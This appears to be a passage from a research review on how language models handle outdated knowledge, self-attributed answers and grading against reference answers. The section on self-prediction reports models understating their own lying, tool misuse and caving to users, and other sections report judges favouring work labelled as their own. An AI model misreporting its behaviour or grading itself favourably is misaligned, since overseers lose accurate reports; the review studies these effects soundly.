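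In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) looked for cutoffs in models' answers instead. They used a language model to draw about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles published from 2021 to 2025, then checked these by hand and kept 1,713, roughly seven for each week. The same language model scored the tested models' replies from 0 to 2 against reference answers, and its scores agreed well with those of two human graders (kappa 0.81 and 0.83). The researchers then used a statistical procedure to find the dates at which a model's average score dropped.

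Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the drop came in September 2023, ten months before the declared cutoff. When the researchers asked that model for its cutoff, it answered September 2021.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the separate drops within one model may correspond to phases of its training. But in their table, at least eleven models from nine companies show a drop in the second half of February 2023, and companies that train separately are unlikely to have all ended a phase in the same two weeks. A more likely cause seems to be something in the questions or in web text that the companies share. Whatever the cause, models' knowledge becomes sparse well before the declared cutoff, so an outdated answer about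 an event from the last year or two before the cutoff is weak evidence of over-trust.

### Older names that beat newer ones

The recovery test avoids this problem by checking the weights for the newer fact. Hossain and colleagues applied it to 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 among heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They took the changes from Wikidata and kept only direct successions in which the predecessor had served for at least 180 days. They tested four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and left out instruction-tuned models because chat training would obscure what the weights contribute.

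In the main experiment, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two names, rather than having it write answers. They averaged the probabilities per token so that names of different lengths were comparable, and took the more probable name as the model's preference. A record is a parametric temporal conflict if the model prefers the older name without a date but the newer one when a date is added ("As of 2013, who was..."). The filter drops records in which the newer name stays improbable even with the date. The table gives percentages.

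| Model | Older name leads, plain question | Newer name passes the filter | Conflicts among records that pass | Conflicts among all outdated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0 | 28.2 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4 | 39.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0 | 64.6 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 66.1 | 10.3 | 12.6 |

The last column is calculated from the others. For Llama, 66.1% of records pass the filter, and 10.3% of those is 6.8% of all records. Llama prefers the outdated name in 54.0% of all records, and 6.8 is 12.6% of 54.0. So in about one in eight of the cases where Llama preferred the outdated name, the test shows that the newer name was available to it. For the smallest Qwen model, it is about one in 45.

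The models preferred the outdated name in 53% or 54% of records, but this is weak evidence of a bias towards the past, because a model with no information about an office would favour the older of two names about half the time. The dated questions are more informative, because the newer name was the right answer and the models preferred it in 47.5% to 50.5% of records, no better than chance. Some places in the collection are obscure, including more than one called Fântânele, and a small model may well have no information about who runs them.

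Ignorance therefore probably explains most of the outdated preferences, though the filter alone can't establish that. It set aside about 2,965 of Llama's records. Even if the older name led in all of them, they would make up only 63% of Llama's 4,723 outdated preferences. In at least another quarter of those preferences, the newer name passed the filter but the older one stayed ahead despite the date. The definition of a conflict excludes these cases, though some may be the most persistent preferences. But a name needs a probability of only about 5% per token to pass the filter. Passing shows that the model produces the name fairly readily, but not that it connects the name with the right years. The chance-level accuracy on dated questions suggests that the connection was usually missing.

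Some of the conflicts may also be due to chance. Before filtering, adding the date switched 2.4% of the smallest model's records from the older name to the newer one, but the published totals imply that it switched about 1.9% the other way. For Llama, the figures are 7.3% and 2.8%, so random switching alone doesn't explain the change.

Conflicts were most frequent for heads of state, at 6.6% to 23.5% of records depending on the model. These are among the best-known offices, and a conflict can arise only when a model knows both the older and the newer name. Models that could recover more of the newer names also had more conflicts. If that pattern continues in larger models, a larger share of their outdated preferences will come from conflict rather than ignorance. Hossain and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, because their four models also differ in family and training date.

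They suspect that older facts prevail over newer ones because they appeared more often in training, but they tested this only indirectly. The overlap between models gives the idea little support. Of 1,287 records that were conflicts in at least one model, only 6 were conflicts in all four. If the amount of text about the earlier office-holder determined which fact prevailed, one would expect more overlap, although the models also differ in which newer names they have learned.

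### Reversing the preference

The researchers then tried several ways of getting the model to answer with the newer name in conflict cases. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each one worked.

| Model | Year before the question | Request for the current fact | Patching, best layer | Edit along one direction | Random edit of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61.4 | 41.6 | 72.3 | 51.5 | 25.7 |
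| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.2 | 27.8 | 85.1 | 61.7 | 17.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.4 | 15.4 | 82.4 | 29.3 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.5 | 19.3 | 81.6 | 38.2 | 31.2 |

Putting a year in front of the question ("In 2013: Who is...") put the newer name ahead in 61% to 81% of cases. These cases counted as conflicts only because a very similar date cue had already reversed the order of the names, so the result shows that the effect usually survives a change of wording, not how often a date would correct an outdated answer. The researchers also chose a year when the newer person held the office, whereas a user would give today's date. Asking for "the current, most up-to-date fact" worked much less often.

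Patching shows where in the network the date takes effect. These models have 28 or 32 layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers ran a model on the dated question and saved one layer's activations at the last token. They then ran it on the plain question and substituted the saved activations at the same layer and position. If the model then favored the newer name, the substituted activations carried enough of the date's effect to reverse its preference.

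Patching did almost nothing in roughly the first 60% of the layers, but at the best layer it reversed 72% to 85% of cases. Some of this difference is to be expected, because activations at the last token turn into the prediction of the next word near the end of the network. Llama's best layer was its last, where copying the activations means copying much of the answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) also traces conflicts between stored facts to the final layers, though its interventions worked much less well on real-world facts.

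The edit along one direction doesn't need a dated version of the question being tested. The researchers worked out how the date changes the activations on average and added that change to the activations for the plain question, where h stands for one layer's activations and α sets the strength:

Δ = average of [h(question with date) − h(question)]

h′ = h + αΔ

Any large change might reverse a model's preference between two names when one is only slightly ahead, so the researchers also tested a random change of the same size. In the two Qwen models, the real direction worked at least twice as often as the random one. In Mistral and Llama, it worked more often by only 5 and 7 percentage points. The random change reversed 18% to 31% of cases, which suggests that the older name's lead was often slim.

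The edit also worked in 41% to 46% of cases when the researchers applied it at an early layer, where patching had almost no effect, so its success does not show that the preference is located in one place in the network. On offices left out of the calculation of Δ, the edit reversed 32% to 54% of conflicts but also changed 15% to 22% of answers that involved no conflict. The researchers also could not reliably detect conflicts from the activations alone. Their detector scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

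These experiments give the best direct evidence that a model can have a newer fact in its weights and still favor an older one, but they measured something quite different from a model giving an outdated answer. When the base models wrote freely about conflict cases after a plain question, they produced the older name 0% to 10% of the time and the newer one 0% to 21% of the time. Mostly they named someone else or gave no name, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." When the year came before the question, they wrote the newer name in only 1% to 15% of cases. Base models are not trained to answer questions, so assistants could behave quite differently.

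The newer name in a record was not always the current one. One record pairs Nicolas Sarkozy with François Hollande as France's head of state. A model could encode the fact that Emmanuel Macron succeeded Hollande in 2017 and still rank one former president above the other when the question is in the present tense. Because both names are out of date, a preference for Sarkozy is weak evidence of whether the model would give an outdated answer.

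### Whether changing facts are harder to correct

A document may correct a model's outdated memory. A sensible reader would believe a report of a new president more readily than a report of a new capital city, since presidents change more often. Two teams led from the University of Copenhagen tested whether models do the same and reached opposite conclusions in 2024.

Fierro and colleagues sorted types of fact by whether they can change. For each of six models, they picked facts that the model had answered correctly and confidently, replaced each answer with a random one of the same type, and asked the model to complete a sentence after a prompt of the form "Imagine that...". Four of the six models gave the new answer most often for changeable facts. Falcon, for instance, did so for 61% of changeable facts and 45% of unchanging facts with a single answer. The original LLaMA showed the reverse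 pattern, at 59% and 72%. The models were also less confident about changeable facts to begin with. But the prompt tells the model to imagine that the new answer is true, so completing the sentence with that answer doesn't show that the model would rely on the same claim in a document.

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, used Wikipedia passages in which they had replaced the true answer with another. They sampled several answers with and without the passage, grouped the answers by meaning, and measured how far the passage shifted the probabilities:

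CP = (1 / (R × U)) × Σᵣ Σᵤ KL(pᵣ, pᵤ)

Here R is the number of groups without the passage and U the number with it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A high score means the passage changed the answers a lot. Scores were lower for facts that change than for static ones, which suggests that changing facts are harder to correct.

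Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) repeated both studies in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* to find out why they disagree, and reproduced both original results. They also applied each study's measure to the other's facts. On the *DYNAMICQA* facts, Llama 2 Chat adopted the passage's answer for 72.5% of static facts and 57.7% of changing ones, though its shift scores for the two groups were close (6.86 and 6.61).

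After the swap, the results depended more on the facts than on the measure. On the *MuLan* facts, the shift score was higher for changeable facts in all three models tested. In Llama 2 Chat, for example, it was 7.12 against 5.95. On the *DYNAMICQA* facts, three of four models failed the "imagine" test more often for changing facts, and the fourth showed almost no difference.

The label "changing" means different things in the two collections. Marjanović and colleagues inferred change from the number of edits on Wikipedia, but an edit may only correct a mistake or substitute a synonym. They used the same kinds of question for changing and static facts, including who directed a film, which doesn't change. Dey and colleagues found that 1,369 of the 2,495 facts labeled as changing had an edit count of 2, one more than the static facts.

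Fame may account for the rest, since people edit the pages of famous subjects more often. *Three Regimes* found that models that had already answered were less likely to abandon facts about famous subjects. The models that Dey and colleagues tested were also slightly more confident about the *DYNAMICQA* facts labelled as changing. The fame explanation is only a guess, because neither study controlled for fame in *DYNAMICQA*. Fierro and colleagues did compare well-known subjects with one another in their own data, and changeable facts were still mostly easier to replace.

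The *MuLan* collection is the better test of changeable facts, and it gives the same result under both measures, but that result may not extend to other models. Dey and colleagues repeated the "imagine" test with three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The middle-sized model replaced changeable facts more often than unchanging ones (47% against 38%), while the smallest and largest showed practically no difference. Dey and colleagues regard the question as open, but there is no good evidence that models resist replacing changeable facts more than unchanging ones. Since the replacement answers in both studies were false, neither shows how readily a model accepts a true update.

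### Questions dated beyond a model's knowledge

In their survey of how models handle time, Li and colleagues distinguish questions whose answers are too recent to be in a model's weights from questions that don't have a settled answer yet. No model can know the answers to the second kind, so any differences between models on these questions must come from how they handle not knowing.

In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models questions such as who will hold an office in 2050, and accepted only "Unknown" as correct. GPT-4o gave that answer 99.4% of the time and Llama 3 8B 2.0% of the time. Larger models did not always do better. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 98.2%, while the much larger Llama 3 70B scored 28.9% and its successor of the same size, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 78.7%. Zhu and colleagues credit instruction tuning for the best results, which fits these figures. A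 model that names someone for 2050 relies too heavily on its stored knowledge, which cannot contain the answer. However, the strict scoring may have penalised some sensible refusals that were worded differently.

The year 2050 is an easy case because it is far beyond anything a model has read about. The *LLMLagBench* questions concern real events just after a model's cutoff, and the prompt told models to write "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. On events after the last detected drop, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 95%, xAI's Grok-4 77%, gpt-oss-120b 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 29% of the questions about the period it knew best, so a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model can tell what it knows. All of these models date from August 2025 or earlier.

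Declining to answer is harder when nothing in the question suggests that the answer may have changed. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether blood lead levels of 15 µg/dL in factory workers call for action. The European Union had made that value its limit in February 2024, after the model's training data ended. The model cited older and less protective American standards without expressing doubt. It omitted the new limit out of ignorance, but it could have known that limits change, so its failure to mention that possibility is closer to over-trust.

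Models can also make the opposite mistake and replace a correct answer learned in training with one from a document about the wrong period. For example, Zhu and colleagues asked who was president of the United States in July 2007 and supplied a passage about Donald Trump's election in November 2024. On such questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 57.3%, and Microsoft's Phi-4's fell from 47.8% to 10.0%. Phi-4 took its answer from the passage 78% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B did so only 3% of the time.

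The researchers also reversed the test by asking about the present and supplying a passage about an earlier office-holder. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.8%, so in some cases the outdated passage led it to give a wrong answer when it had the current one in memory. Dates in the passages partly protected it from being misled. On the questions about the past, GPT-4o took 14.6% of its answers from the passage when dates were included and 39.6% when the researchers had removed them.

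Sometimes a model declines to answer a question even when the answer is in its context. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, invented events for 2030 to 2035, such as a Typhoon Kael that causes floods in Okinawa. They tested Llama 3.1 8B with three methods that retrieve relevant facts and put them in the context. On average, the model answered 17.1% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 72.5%, even when the facts it needed were in the context.

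Ignorance can't explain refusals in those cases. Over-trust in a stored fact can't either, because the weights contain nothing about Typhoon Kael that could compete with the context. Many of the questions require several steps of reasoning, which may have been too hard for a small model. The model may also have treated the events as still in the future, much as some public chatbots have denied the current date. Stating in the prompt that the year is 2036 would help distinguish these explanations, because it would place the events in the past without making the reasoning easier.

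## Experiments that change only who is said to have given the answer

A model that keeps giving an outdated name may be relying on information in its weights, or it may be favoring the name because it has already given it as an answer. The authorship test can separate these explanations because it changes only who is said to have given the answer. If the model then treats the answer differently, the difference comes from the attribution, not from the information in its weights.

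A model uses the same weights to answer a question and to judge that answer later. If it becomes more confident when told that the answer was its own, it is counting the same knowledge twice. Who gave an answer can matter in other cases, since an expert's answer deserves more belief than a stranger's.

### How much confidence the model's own turn adds

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the authorship test on a smaller and a larger model from each of three open families, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The questions came from MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The researchers put each option in turn in either the assistant's message or the user's, then measured the model's confidence in three ways. They asked whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability of the word "true", asked for a percentage, or asked for one of seven phrases from "very low"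 to "very high", which they converted to numbers.

Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, by 15.8 points for the probability of "true", 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options, where the average differences for the six open models ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points.

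The extra confidence made calibration worse. Expected calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across all four options of each question, only one of which is right. A model that gave every option 60% confidence would therefore have an error of 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. The table gives the average error for the six models.

| Way of asking | Base model | Instruction-tuned, answer in its own turn | Instruction-tuned, answer in the user's turn |
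|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The last column shows results for the remedy that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose. After a model has answered, the developer puts its answer into a new user message and asks how likely that answer is to be correct. This requires no retraining. It brings the error close to the base models' for percentages and below theirs for phrases. For the probability of "true", the error is still about twice the base models'.

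Part of this improvement would follow from any general drop in confidence, because three quarters of the answers were wrong by design. A model that gave every option 25% would have a calibration error of zero without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. That strategy would do less well on the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where it would get 0.19 and lower is better. With the remedy, the six models averaged 0.21, 0.35 and 0.18 for the three ways of asking, which is about as good as that strategy or worse. But the remedy did more than lower all confidence equally. Models correctly gave many wrong options almost no confidence in the user's turn, and gave some of the same options up to 60% in their own.

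When the models just answered the questions, the average calibration error was 0.06 for base models, 0.19 for instruction-tuned models without the chat format, and 0.22 for instruction-tuned models with it. Instruction tuning therefore accounts for more than four fifths of the increase, and the chat format for the rest.

The main experiment also provides little evidence about stored facts, because the researchers presented every option as the model's own answer, including those it would never have chosen. In the Ellery example, writing "Lind" into the model's turn should raise its confidence in the correct name, just as writing "Ruiz" raises its confidence in the outdated one. Ownership bias can make a model slow to abandon any answer it has given, but it does not favour old facts over new ones.

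The wording of the prompts also differed slightly. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, the researchers asked about "your answer". When it was in the user's turn, they presented a question "with answer" and asked about "the answer", without saying that the user believed it. The comparison therefore shows what happens when an answer is no longer attributed to the model, but it does not show that this attribution would outweigh a user's firmly stated opinion.

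The effect also varied greatly between models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was only 1.5 points more confident in answers placed in its own turn when it gave percentages and 2.5 points more confident when it chose phrases, although the probability it assigned to "true" rose by 11 points. Size alone does not explain this, because the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 showed differences of 35 and 46 points on the same two measures of stated confidence.

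### Whether models correct errors presented as their own

Extra confidence does more harm if it stops a model from correcting a mistake. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) moved a wrong claim, without changing a character, from the model's own reasoning to another part of the conversation, such as a user's message or a stored memory. Explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, a statistically significant change in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. The models therefore had the knowledge to reject the claim.

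Labelling the claim as a memory worked best in most of the mathematics experiments, while labelling it as a user message worked best in logical deduction. If only ownership mattered, all outside labels should work about equally well. Models may also have learned to check some kinds of message more closely than others.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this failure a "blind spot", meaning that a model misses an error in its own output but corrects the same error when it comes from outside. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models, and *Self-Correction Bench* reports 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the benchmark's errors are ones the model made and left uncorrected, so its correction rate for these in its own output is zero by definition. If a second reading catches a few of them, the difference will look like an effect of authorship.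 Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same planted claim throughout.

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found a much smaller effect. Their prompts differed only in whether they credited an answer to the model itself, credited it to another assistant, or said nothing about its author. On a seven-point reliability scale, 40 model versions rated answers an average of 0.105 points higher when the prompt credited the model itself rather than another assistant. When asked to choose a final answer, however, all 34 versions compared corrected every wrong answer, whether it was credited to the model itself or to another assistant.

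Perfect scores can't show whether the label has an effect, so Satla and Nagaraj also used 60 public reasoning questions on which models made more mistakes. In three groups, models made the correct final choice 0.1, 1.5 and 0.2 percentage points more often when a wrong answer was labelled as their own than when the same answer was labelled as another model's. None of these differences is distinguishable from zero, and all are in the opposite direction to a bias towards keeping their own mistakes. But in one group, models corrected wrong answers labelled as their own 1.4 percentage points less often than unlabelled ones.

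The two experiments gave the models different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. Satla and Nagaraj asked for a final choice, so the models had to consider the options again. Chen and colleagues placed the wrong claim inside the model's reasoning, which a model would normally continue rather than review. *Self-Correction Bench* offers some support for this explanation, because adding a word such as "But" or "However" after an error also led models to correct it, without anyone supplying the right answer or attributing the error to someone else.

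### Holding on to an answer while overreacting to advice

In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues on the latitudes of cities, Gemma 3 12B was too reluctant to change its answer when that answer was shown to it, and overreacted to opposing advice when the answer was hidden. These are separate effects that push in opposite directions. The researchers call the first a choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for the tendency to think better of an option after choosing it.

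The bias was clearest when the adviser's answer was blanked out, so that Gemma received no new information. Gemma never changed its own answer when it could see it, and its confidence in that answer was 21 points too high. When its answer was hidden, its average confidence was almost exactly right.

To measure the response to advice, Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with an ideal reasoner. If p is the confidence in the first answer and a is the adviser's stated accuracy, then confidence after a disagreement should be:

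p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should drop to 63% and it should keep its answer. It should switch only if its confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy. But when Gemma's answer was hidden and the adviser was 70% accurate, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence had been above 96%. Even when the adviser was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, Gemma usually switched if its confidence had been below 77%.

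With the answer hidden, Gemma's average 2.6-fold overreaction would lower its confidence in this example from 80% to about 37%. With the answer visible, the overreaction was about twofold, which alone would lower confidence to 46%, but seeing its own answer would add about 21 points and bring it to 67%, close to the ideal 63%. This calculation applies averages to a single case, but the measured results follow the same pattern. After contrary advice, Gemma's confidence was 30 points too low when its answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. It changed 85.0% of the hidden answers and 39.2% of the visible ones.

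The visible answer therefore made Gemma's final confidence more accurate in these cases, because one bias offset another. A developer who removed only the choice-supportive bias could produce a model that abandons its answers too easily.

The effect of seeing its own earlier answer varies by model. Contrary advice changed 83.8% of GPT-4o's answers when the model could see them and 87.9% when they were hidden, so seeing them made little difference. OpenAI's o1-preview was more like Gemma, at 36.2% and 81.8%. General deference to others does not explain the pattern well either, since Gemma gave supporting advice only about 1.1 times its proper weight.

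Gemma might also have kept its visible answers because it was simply copying them. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers is even, a question it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. It was therefore still using the question, and its knowledge usually overrode an answer shown as its own.

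The prompt that removed the bias credited the visible answer to a different model, but it also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown. Gemma received no such warning about its own accuracy, so the warning may account for some of the change. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) also found that the bias depended heavily on the prompt's wording. It was stronger when the prompt implied that the model controlled the choice, and it may be weaker in larger models.

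In debates between models, labels mostly have the opposite effect. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had copies of the same model answer a question, see one another's answers and answer again. When two copies disagreed, the researchers counted how often a copy took over its partner's answer (conformity) and how often it repeated its own (obstinacy). They describe the gap between the two rates as follows:

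conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / total belief

Here b is the copy's prior confidence in each answer, and w is the extra weight it gives an answer because of who gave it. Because the copies are identical, each should be equally likely to have the better-supported answer, so the difference in b should average to zero. Any large gap that remains must come from the labels.

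For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU questions, the gap between conformity and obstinacy was 0.608, meaning that the model adopted its partner's answer far more often than it kept its own. When Choi and colleagues removed the labels showing which answer was whose, the gap fell to 0.024. Conformity was higher than obstinacy for most of the models and question sets, although Mistral-7B was more obstinate on mathematics problems.

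This result is compatible with ownership bias. In a debate, the label "peer" also identifies the answer that contradicts the model's own, and contradiction strongly influenced Gemma and GPT-4o too. So a model can rate an answer higher for being its own when judging it alone, and still abandon it as soon as another model disagrees.

### Labels on work with no right answer

Labels might matter more when a model has little other information to judge by. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of case with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The ingredients were ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles, so the selections contained none of the model's own wording.

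The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Without labels, they showed no general preference for their own selections once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and differences between the judges.

For the labelled test, Chae and colleagues made 40 pairs for each judge. Each pair matched one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had given almost the same score. They presented each selection both as the judge's own and as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. The label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.43 points over the other label. The selection's true source changed scores by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant.

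Averaged over the ten judges, the label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.15 points relative to the unlabelled scores, and the label "another language model" lowered them by 0.28. About two thirds of the apparent 0.43-point self-preference was therefore a penalty for work attributed to other models. Claude Opus 4.7 favoured work labelled as its own but did not reliably penalise work labelled as another model's, while GPT-5.5 showed only the penalty. An experiment that compares the two labels without an unlabelled version cannot distinguish these two patterns.

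Satla and Nagaraj, who did include unlabelled answers, found a more even split between bonus and penalty. Their total effect was about a quarter as large, on a scale of the same length. Their models judged the reliability of answers, which they could partly check against their parametric knowledge, whereas a model judging originality has no comparable way to check. This may explain the smaller effect, but the two studies differ in other ways, so testing the explanation would require an experiment that varies how much a judge can verify.

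Labelling work as the judge's own can raise some scores and lower others. Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. Proposals labelled as the judge's own scored higher for novelty (by 0.24 points) and excitement (0.21), but lower for feasibility (0.12). Perhaps the label changes what kind of proposal the judge expects, as well as how much it favours the author.

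### Preferences that follow an assigned name

Lehr and colleagues tested what models associate with their own names, with no answer to judge. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked each model to write one of two model names next to every word. On the companies' public websites, the models matched their own name with the pleasant words and the rival's with the unpleasant ones in 87% to 98% of cases.

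GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the researchers queried it through OpenAI's API, without the website's system prompt. It favoured itself in 51% of cases against Claude and 53% against Gemini, no better than chance, probably because it could not correctly identify itself. When asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

When a single line told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, its preference for its own name returned, to 91% against Claude and 94% against Gemini. When the line said it was the rival instead, GPT-4o favoured its real name in less than 1% of cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less affected by the assigned name. When told that it was ChatGPT, it still chose Gemini for the favourable pairing 56% of the time.

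Telling GPT-4o "You are not ChatGPT" did not make it favour ChatGPT and often strengthened its preference for the rival, so mentioning a name was not enough to produce the preference. Models also favoured themselves over an invented system called Kingo, which they could not have learned about in training. Gemini's preference did not change when it was instructed to be neutral, which counts against the idea that it was only role-playing to please the user.

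These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong. The task forces a choice between two names for every word, so a very slight preference, repeated each time, produces a score near 100%. The preference could also come from ordinary patterns in text, since people and companies usually describe themselves favourably and a model trained on their writing may do the same.

Whatever its origin, this preference isn't over-trust in parametric knowledge, because pairing "wonderful" with a product name is neither correct nor incorrect. The preference would matter more where it affects a decision, and Lehr and colleagues report that it also appeared when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies.

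### Flattering predictions about oneself

A model's account of its own behaviour can be checked against what it does. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models behaved in nine sets of tests, including tests of lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They also asked each model how often it would behave in these ways, and how often "capable AI agents in general" would. The logic is the same as in experiments that change who is said to have given an answer, except that here the change is in whose behaviour the model predicts.

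Models' predictions about themselves contained very little information specific to the model. When models were given a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their measured behaviour. Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But their predictions about AI agents in general reached 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. The largest models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

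The wording affected how favourable the predictions were. In the six sets of tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower if they had seen the test questions. In tests of ability, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves.

The models behaved worse than they predicted. Their reports from a description understated harmful behaviour by an average of 19 points, and by 42 points in one set of tests on the misuse of tools and similar conduct. The psychology of self-enhancement distinguishes bias from error, and a difference like this could be a bias without being an error if the models really did behave better than most. Here it is also an error, because the reports do not match the measured behaviour, which provides an impartial standard.

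Ignorance explains why the models could not tell which situations would bring out their worst behaviour, but not why their mistakes tended to be flattering. The cause may be narrow. Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and a model may have learned to state that it would refuse without any general tendency to rate itself highly. The higher predictions for ability are harder to explain this way. Blandfort and Pawar had predicted in advance that self-reports would understate harmful behaviour, but they added the comparison between "you" and AI agents in general after seeing the test results, so the exact size of the difference needs confirmation.

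Training four models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions about the kinds of behaviour in the records, but it also changed that behaviour. The models then partly described how they had behaved before the training, so their knowledge of themselves was out of date.

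## Experiments with models as graders

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another, because there are too many answers for people to read. An LLM judge can err by relying on its parametric knowledge when instructed to rely on a reference answer, or by giving its own answers higher marks than they deserve. These errors can look alike, because a judge that has learned something false will probably state it when answering a question and accept it when grading.

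### Grading against a false reference answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026) tested whether model judges follow a reference answer that contradicts their parametric knowledge. They took about 3,450 questions from PopQA, NQ-Open (questions typed into Google), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds), and replaced the true reference answers with false ones. In a "random swap", the false answer was another answer of the same type from the same collection, so Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. In a "plausible swap", GPT-5 wrote a mistake that a person might make, such as saying that Iceland is a series of glaciers rather than volcanoes.

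GPT-4o wrote two answers to each question, one stating the true answer and one the false answer. Thirteen judges graded both answers against both references. Lee and colleagues calculated a judge's accuracy separately for each reference:

ACCᵃ = (1 / 2N) × Σᵢ Σ_b 1[ŷᵢ(a,b) = yᵢ(a,b)]

Here N is the number of questions, a is the reference the judge sees (true or false), and b is the answer it grades (true or false). The judge's verdict is ŷ. The verdict the instructions call for is y, which is "correct" if a and b match and "incorrect" if they don't. Each verdict that matches y adds 1 to the sum. A judge that always followed the reference would score 100% with either reference. A judge that ignored the reference and graded answers by whether they were true would score 100% with the true reference and 0% with the false one. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% with both.

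The table gives percentages for random swaps on SciQ. The last two columns break down accuracy with the false reference by kind of verdict.

| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepts the false answer, which matches | Rejects the true answer, which doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
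| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B scored close to 50% because they rejected most answers of both kinds. They rejected the true answer because it contradicted the false reference, so they had not simply replaced the reference with their own knowledge, but they also rejected the false answer that matched it. Qwen2.5-72B came closer to grading from memory, since it accepted 77% of the true answers that contradicted the reference. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B accepted most answers that were either true or matched the reference. Lee and colleagues attribute the failures in general to over-reliance on parametric knowledge, but the judges relied on it in different ways.

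GPT-4o may also have been unwilling to call a false statement correct. Its instructions defined a correct answer as one that contains the important information in the reference and nothing that contradicts it. To follow them, GPT-4o had to write "correct" beside the statement that Mowgli's main enemy is Bing Russell. When the researchers told GPT-4o that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and that it should use only the reference, its drop in accuracy on SciQ shrank from 48.7 points to 34.1. An unclear task therefore explains some of the failures, but not most. Asking whether an answer matches the reference, instead of whether it is correct, would test this explanation more directly.

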